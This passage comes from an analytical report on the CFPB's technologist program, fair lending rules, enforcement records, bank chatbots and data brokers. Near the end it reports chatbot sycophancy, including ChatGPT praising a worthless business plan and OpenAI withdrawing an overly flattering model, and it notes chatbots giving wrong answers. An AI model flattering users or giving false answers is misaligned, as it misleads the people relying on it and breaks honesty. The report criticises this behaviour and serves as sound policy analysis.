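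The courts could restore the effects test. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued over the rule in May 2026. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Two courts are now considering the rule and might disagree.

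Some lenders will still have to test their models. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have their own strict anti-discrimination rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. A national lender may find it simpler to test one model for every state than to keep a separate one for these three, at least while the challenge to New Jersey's rule is undecided.

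### Investigating firms

In an enforcement investigation, the Bureau has to ask for the right records, and the firm's lawyers will try to narrow the request. *Working with Technologists* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) explains to state enforcers how technical staff can help with this. Its four writers had all been senior technologists at the Bureau, the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department. Georgetown Law's template (2025), which agencies can copy and adapt, lists the tasks at each stage of a case, from spotting a suspicious practice to checking a settlement. Both documents are recommendations, so they show only what the Bureau's technologists could have done.

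Firms under investigation often offer a sample of their data. Meyer told Sherman and colleagues that firms design these samples to show they have done nothing wrong, and that offices with a technologist learned to take all the data instead. Their rule was "sampling is for ice cream." She is right to distrust a sample the firm has picked, but a random sample that the agency draws itself can be adequate for measuring a gap in approval rates between groups. A sample of 1,000 applicants from each group would estimate each group's approval rate to within about three percentage points. Investigators need the full data to find rare events and to retrain a model. Taking all of it also means storing many people's financial records, which is a real risk for an agency with weak security.

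The firm may say instead that it has no such records. Meyer would then ask what it uses for version control, the software that stores every past state of a program's code. Edelson said on the same podcast that she might save her code several times a day, and that a firm can normally tell which version was running where at any time. So if a lender changed its model in March and refusals jumped in April, an investigator can ask for both versions and compare them. Edelson called it "ludicrous" to suggest that code history or months of system logs might not exist. That is a fair assumption about code at a large technology firm, but it is probably too confident about logs, which many firms delete on a schedule, and about small lenders that rent their software.

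Other records show what a firm was trying to do. For a suspected dark pattern, Meyer would ask for the performance targets of the team that built the screen and for the A/B tests, in which a firm shows different versions of a screen to different users and compares the results. Suppose a loan app's team had a target of selling more insurance, tested a clear "No thanks" button against a faint gray link, saw that the link doubled sales, and kept it. A lawyer could argue from the screen alone that it misled people, and could use the test results to show that the firm knew what the link did.

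Technologists can also help at the end of a case. The template from Georgetown Law recommends turning vague goals such as "improve transparency" into specific technical commitments and working out how the agency will monitor them. An order about a lending model might require the firm to repeat its tests each time it retrains the model and to keep the rejected alternatives for inspection. Firms may benefit too. One official said in Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Law Enforcement Enhanced By States' Tech Hiring Push* that an expert can help enforcers think through whether their demands are technically feasible.

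### How much of this the technologists did

The January 2025 findings are the strongest evidence that the program affected the Bureau's work. The CFPB introduced them with a description of the Technologist Program and credited the alternative models to an "interdisciplinary team" of technologists, examiners, lawyers and economists, without saying who did what. The Bureau probably did not need the new hires to measure the disparities, because it was already doing this in 2013, when it and the Justice Department made the auto lender Ally pay $98 million over higher prices for minority borrowers. The data scientists most likely did a good part of rebuilding the lender's machine learning model with debiasing tools, which is much closer to what the Bureau hired them to do.

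Outsiders cannot check the quality of that work because the Bureau published no data and named no lender. The officials who released the findings also had a reason to show the program at its best, since a new administration was about to take over. Still, the findings are fairly modest. The officials wrote that alternatives "appeared able" to reduce disparities, which is unlikely wording for anyone trying to exaggerate.

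The program deserves much less credit for the circulars. The Bureau issued the first on May 26, 2022, three months after the pilot began and six weeks before the Bureau advertised for designers, product managers and engineers. Meyer, who was already Chief Technologist, and the pilot's data scientists may have advised on it. But it addressed whether using a complicated algorithm excuses a lender from a legal duty, a question a lawyer could answer alone. The Bureau had more technologists by September 2023, when it issued the second circular, but that circular also addressed a legal question.

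The evidence linking technologists to particular enforcement orders is weaker still. Chopra and Meyer wrote in March 2024 that technologists were working on enforcement investigations, but they named no case, and Meyer named no Bureau order when she described this work in 2025. In October 2024 the Bureau ordered Apple and Goldman Sachs to pay more than $89 million together over the Apple Card, partly because Apple had failed to pass on tens of thousands of customers' disputes to the bank. Technologists worked at the Bureau then and may well have worked on the case. An engineer could have traced where the disputes got stuck, but cardholders' complaints could also have led an ordinary investigator to the problem.

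## Public remarks on algorithms, chatbots and data surveillance

Chopra and Meyer signed their public statements or made them in interviews, so the statements are much easier to trace than the casework. The claim they repeated most often was that consumer finance law applies to a firm whatever technology it uses.

### The argument that existing law applies

On April 25, 2023, Chopra and the heads of the FTC, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's civil rights division issued the *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*. They wrote that "existing legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems" just as they apply to other practices. They warned that discrimination can come from skewed data, from models that even their developers do not understand, and from wrong assumptions about the people a system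 will be used on. They noted that the statement created no new obligations.

In *Director Chopra's Prepared Remarks on the Interagency Enforcement Policy Statement*, Chopra cited an analysis of 2 million mortgage applications that found algorithms were 80 percent more likely to reject Black families than white families with similar finances. Mortgage companies had replied that the researchers lacked some of the data behind the decisions. Chopra answered that this was the problem, since outsiders could not see how the algorithms worked. The missing data might explain some of the gap, so the analysis does not establish bias. But examiners, unlike outside researchers, can demand that data, which is a good argument for putting data scientists on examination teams.

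In March 2024 Chopra and Meyer said that the Bureau's technologists were checking whether firms complied with federal law, and that the Bureau would keep issuing guidance on what existing law required of new business practices. That August, Meyer and the Bureau's general counsel, Seth Frotman, signed a comment to the Treasury in which the Bureau said that firms should not use a new technology if they cannot do so lawfully.

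By June 2026 Meyer was saying that "every law is an AI law". She told The Capitol Forum that no law or regulation has an exception for technology that is "really complex". Her claim was much broader than Chopra's in 2023, which was about civil rights laws.

### Objections to the argument

Some lawyers thought the claim was too obvious to need stating. Nahra wrote in *Four Federal Agencies Reaffirm Authority to Monitor Automated Systems for Unlawful Discrimination* that the 2023 statement "does not break any new ground". The bloggers at Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor made the same complaint. Frotman and Meyer answered that institutions "sometimes behave as if there are exceptions", though they named none.

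The Bureau had given firms some reason to expect special treatment. Under earlier directors it issued no-action letters, in which staff said they did not intend to act against a firm over a particular product. In 2017, the online lender Upstart received one that covered how ECOA applied to its automated lending model. Frotman and Meyer wrote that such programs had sometimes waived "(or at least purported to waive)" legal protections, including those against discrimination.

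The claim is also less obvious when it is unclear which law covers a business. Suppose a bank buys fraud-risk scores for its applicants from a vendor and turns away everyone with a high score. The vendor may think of itself as a security company, but Frotman and Meyer wrote that such vendors are typically subject to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 law that lets people see and dispute the information credit bureaus hold about them. Some vendors would not expect the law to cover them and might well contest it.

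Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB, FTC, DOJ, EEOC issue joint statement on enforcement efforts* (2023) also criticized the statement's tone, noting that the agencies gave "minimal acknowledgment" to the benefits of automated systems. It pointed out that the Bureau's list of its actions on advanced technology included a proposed registry of firms under consumer protection orders. The registry would have covered these firms whether or not they used algorithms, so including it overstated the Bureau's work on advanced technology.

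The more serious objection is that a law can have no exception for AI and still fail to cover a harm that AI causes. Babwah Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025) looked for such gaps in several industries in *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* Antitrust law often requires proof that competitors made an agreement, and that proof is hard to find when landlords all follow the same pricing software. Most states forbid insurers to discriminate by religion but do not forbid them to use other data that predicts it.

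Babwah Brennen and his co-authors found that lending was better covered, because federal fair lending law treats an algorithm's decision like a loan officer's. But they noted that states' general consumer protection laws usually apply only after someone has been harmed, and do not require a firm to test its model before using it. The Bureau's examinations partly made up for this at the lenders it supervised.

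The argument also depends on what existing law requires at the time. ECOA still applied to algorithms after the Bureau removed the effects test in 2026, but it protected fewer people.

People who want to roll back new AI laws start from much the same premise as Meyer. Babwah Brennen and colleagues point out that they argue existing consumer protections cover the most worrying risks, so new laws are unnecessary. Meyer concludes that agencies should enforce the existing laws, which requires an agency with the staff and the will to bring cases. Her argument is therefore a weaker reason to do without new laws now than it was in 2024.

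Some firms wanted new rules for a different reason. Finextra's *CFPB and American Fintech Council stake out AI positions to Treasury* reports that the council, an industry group, asked for a single framework that would override differing state laws. A lender that operates in 50 states can reasonably object to those differences, though a single framework could easily be weaker than the strictest states' rules.

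### The 2023 chatbot report

The Bureau's best-known application of the argument was to customer service. CFPB's *Chatbots in Consumer Finance*, published on June 6, 2023, drew on complaints from the public, a review of what the ten largest commercial banks offered, and outside studies and market research. All ten banks had chatbots. Most of the industry still used simple ones that match keywords or offer a menu, though some banks had begun to build on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

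The Bureau estimated that about 37 percent of the US population, or 98 million people, had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The percentage came from an article that the market research firm Insider Intelligence published on December 14, 2022, so it was partly a forecast. Ninety-eight million is 37 percent of about 265 million, which is roughly the number of adults in the country, but a little under 30 percent of the whole population.

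In the complaints, consumers described how the chatbots failed. One person received a debt collection notice for a debt they said they did not owe. The collector's chat kept telling them to log in, but they had no account. Someone else had a credit card payment due that day, could not get past the virtual assistant, and expected a late fee. The Bureau used the term "doom loops" for exchanges like these, which repeat without leading to an answer or a person. They tend to start when the chatbot cannot handle the problem.

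The report did not distinguish as carefully between chatbots and bad service in general. One complaint it quoted came from a customer who had failed to get two successive "chat agents" to open a dispute and was now talking to a third. Those agents may well have been people. The customer was badly treated either way, but if the agents were people, replacing a chatbot would not have solved the problem.

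Banks have a financial reason to tolerate some of this. The Bureau cited an estimate that a chatbot saves about $0.70 per interaction compared with a human agent. A typical credit card late fee at the time was $32. If a chatbot causes one customer in 40 to pay late, the bank saves about $28 on the 40 conversations and collects another $32 from that customer. The bank loses money if such customers leave, but they will do so only if leaving is easy.

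Meyer explained the Bureau's chatbot report in public more than anyone except Chopra. She told Marketplace in *For banking customers, AI chatbots may have trust issues* (2023) that "working on chatbots and doom loops" was the first time her extended family had immediately understood what she was talking about. This suggests she worked on the report herself. It is unclear whether other technologists did. The joint statement of March 2024 lists the report among the Bureau's research but does not credit them.

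### What a wrong answer can breach

The report was not meant to impose obligations, so a firm could only be in violation of some other law. The blog post *The CFPB has entered the chat* listed three ways a firm could fall short: giving customers inaccurate information, failing to fix problems that keep them from getting at their money or making payments, and failing to protect their data. Any of these can violate the federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, and the Bureau had already found violations when human agents gave customers wrong information.

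A bank can also break the law if its chatbot fails to recognize that a customer is disputing a transaction. Under federal rules on electronic payments, a bank that receives notice of an error generally has ten business days to investigate, or must credit the money provisionally if it needs longer. If a customer types "I never made this $300 transfer" and the chatbot replies with a link to a page about transfers, the ten days have probably begun, but nobody at the bank is investigating. Chopra made this point in an Associated Press interview, saying that federal law gives customers rights over debts and disputed transactions (Sweet, 2023, *Customer service chatbots used by banks raises concerns for consumer watchdog*).

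Banks disputed how far these duties go. The Dodd–Frank Act requires large banks to answer customers' requests for information about their accounts. In 2022 the Bureau asked the public about obstacles to good customer service. Banker & Tradesman reported that three banking trade groups replied that the law did not let the Bureau regulate customer service. They were probably right that no law requires service to be pleasant or human, but that is a weak defense for a bank whose chatbot gives a false account balance or ignores a dispute.

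Meyer disliked the word "hallucination" for a chatbot's made-up answer, because it gave "a little too much humanity to a robot". Her test for a firm considering a chatbot was whether the chatbot might give an answer "that you would never let a bank teller say out loud". The test is useful because banks already have rules about what tellers may say, and a manager can apply it without knowing how the software works. If anything it is too lenient, because a chatbot, unlike a teller, can give thousands of people the same wrong answer before anyone notices. It also doesn't catch doom loops, in which the customer gets no help even though each answer may be true.

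Language models are now far more accurate than the ones the Bureau cited in 2023, so its evidence on made-up answers is out of date. A better model should also understand more of what customers ask. But it cannot open a dispute or pass the customer to a person unless the bank sets it up to, and many of the complaints were about chatbots failing to do these things.

### Complaints and the 95 percent figure

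The American Bankers Association responded to the report by citing a survey in which 95 percent of Americans said they were happy with their bank's customer service. The survey was from the previous October and asked about customer service as a whole, according to DP Tribune's *Banking industry pushes back on CFPB's warning over use of AI chatbots*. It therefore provides little evidence about chatbots. The American Bankers Association's *National Survey* (2025) again reported that consumers were happy with their banks.

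The survey and the complaints can both be accurate. Suppose 40 of a bank's 1,000 customers have a difficult dispute in a given year and the chatbot fails to help half of them. If everyone else is content, 98 percent of customers are still satisfied.

The complaints are good evidence that doom loops happen and of how they happen, but they cannot show how common the problem is. Meyer spoke of "a huge number of people begging for help", but the Bureau published no count of chatbot complaints, and a count would have meant little without the number of conversations that went well. People who complain to a regulator are unusually angry or persistent, and many others give up, so the complaints could overstate or understate the problem.

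The Bureau could have had examiners draw a random sample of a bank's chat logs and check how many customers with a dispute ended up with an open case. Technologists would have been well suited to this work, but the Bureau has not published any such study.

### Big Tech and purchase data

Chopra's remarks on surveillance were mostly about who collects financial data and what else they can do with it. In April 2023 he said that technology companies and financial institutions were "amassing massive amounts of data" and using it to decide who gets a loan and which advertisements people see. At an Axios event that November, he said AI could concentrate "enormous" power in a few companies and their top executives (Carobus, 2023, *CFPB Director Chopra addresses AI concerns*).

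Chopra's main example was payments. He told state attorneys general in 2024 that large technology companies were trying to become payment processors, which would give them data on people's transactions, according to Singer, Stempson and Chun in *Attorney General Alliance Meeting Recap*. A company that processes someone's payments to a pharmacy, a bar and a divorce lawyer can guess things the person has told nobody, and if it also sells advertising, it has a reason to use those guesses. Chopra also told the attorneys general that he supported the fight to stop federal law from overriding state privacy laws, the opposite of what the American Fintech Council wanted.

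In November 2023 the Bureau proposed to supervise large providers of digital wallets and payment apps much as it supervises banks. It finalized the rule a year later, and Congress overturned it in 2025. According to Meyer's Columbia biography, she helped lead the Bureau's efforts on Big Tech in finance, but it does not name them. In their 2024 statement, Chopra and Meyer also list a Bureau study of the short-range radio chips that let people pay by tapping a phone. Technologists could have helped with the study, but Chopra and Meyer do not credit them with it.

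Chopra worried about large companies partly because of their effect on competition. Asked in January 2025 for advice to the incoming administration, he warned against "crowning corporate royalty" and said small companies should not need "permission slips" from the biggest ones, according to Washington AI Network's *CFPB Director Rohit Chopra Discusses AI Oversight* (2025).

Meyer said less about data collection while she was in office. In the Marketplace interview, she worried about frustrated customers frantically typing personal details into a chat window, thinking a person might answer. Unlike a bank's website, which mostly gives out information, a chatbot also collects it, and the bank has to store and protect whatever customers type.

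### The data broker rule

Data brokers collect personal information and sell it, usually without dealing with the people it describes. Chopra said in April 2024 that the Bureau would propose rules for data brokers under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Publicnow (2024) reported that he quoted an executive order in which President Biden warned that such data could be used for "intrusive surveillance, scams, blackmail, and other violations of privacy."

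The act restricts who may buy a consumer report and for what purposes, such as deciding on a loan or a job. Many brokers say the act does not cover them because they do not sell reports for those purposes. Under a rule the Bureau proposed in December 2024, a broker that sold information about a person's income, credit history, credit score or debt payments would generally have counted as a consumer reporting agency, whatever the buyer did with the data. For example, a broker could no longer have sold a list of people with low incomes and heavy debts to marketers, or to scammers posing as marketers.

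The proposal is slightly at odds with the argument that existing law already applies. Chopra was relying on a 1970 law, but he thought a new rule was needed to make clear that it covered companies that had denied this for years. That seems the right approach where coverage is in doubt, because a rule gives firms notice and a chance to object. But rulemaking is slow, and the Bureau proposed the rule less than two months before Chopra lost his job. Under Vought, it withdrew the proposal in May 2025, saying a rule was not necessary or appropriate at that time.

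The evidence does not show that technologists worked on the data broker rule. In a March 2024 CFPB press release about technologists, Chopra said that technology was fundamental to the Bureau's work, "from cracking down on data abuses and shoddy AI" to tracking Big Tech. According to the accompanying statement, technologists also worked on "other regulatory proceedings", which might include rulemaking. They may have explained to the rule's drafters how brokers combine and resell data, but the main question, how to define a consumer report, was one for lawyers.

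### Meyer's views since 2025

Meyer resigned in February 2025, so her later remarks do not represent Bureau policy. According to the Benton Institute's *5 questions for Erie Meyer*, she spoke to Politico that April about how consumer protection law already covers AI, how chatbots could violate financial regulations, and whether DOGE was making the government more efficient. On the first two topics, she continued arguments she had made in office.

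Her work has since moved beyond finance. At Georgetown, she and Stephanie Nguyen, a former FTC chief technologist, cataloged cases of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. In one case, she recalled, ChatGPT praised a plan to sell "shit on a stick" as a business idea. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of its model in 2025 and announced this on its blog. Meyer told The Capitol Forum that the company could also have told the affected users that the praise came from a faulty model, much as a manufacturer recalls a product.

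She suspects that companies choose to make their chatbots flatter users because flattery keeps people coming back. She cited research in which users were more likely to return to a more sycophantic chatbot, and pointed out that the researchers had a non-sycophantic one for comparison, so flattery is avoidable. The research is decent evidence that companies have an incentive to flatter users, but it does not establish that any company acted on it. In 2025, OpenAI attributed its chatbot's flattery to giving too much weight to short-term user feedback, which could be an honest mistake.

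In June 2026 Meyer called on state attorneys general to hold AI companies liable. She began with two mass shootings, in Florida and British Columbia, whose perpetrators had used ChatGPT. She said OpenAI staff had flagged the Canadian shooter's messages as frightening and the company had banned the shooter, who was later able to rejoin.

Meyer's legal theory is mostly about whether companies are honest about safety. She wants attorneys general to compare what a company told the public, investors and regulators with what its executives knew and what it did. Her model is the litigation against the tobacco company Philip Morris, which she said centered on executives concealing a danger they knew about and did not require a court to dissect a cigarette. Similarly, an investigator could ask for a chatbot's test results and its developers' bonus targets without first establishing how a language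 model works.

This approach is more practical than trying to prove that a chatbot caused a shooting, since a person who commits one usually has many other problems. But it only works if the company lied. A company that openly says its chatbot may give harmful answers might escape liability, and a broken promise to spend more on safety is not fraud if the company meant to keep it. Meyer said attorneys general "don't even need somebody like me" to ask the basic questions. That is probably true, but they would still need a technologist to help them understand the answers.

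Meyer also said technologists from the Bureau, the FTC and the Justice Department "are all working in the states" and local governments now. She gave no numbers. "All" is probably an exaggeration, because eight months earlier she had said some technologists were still at the Bureau and the FTC.

When Meyer gave the interview, Florida's attorney general had already opened a criminal investigation, and the state was relying on product liability, the law on defective products. She said she had had no contact with the attorney general. Meyer puts more weight on whether companies lied, but she told The Capitol Forum that the two approaches could work together. She also praised a letter from 42 attorneys general asking for changes to AI platforms and for data on how the platforms worked.
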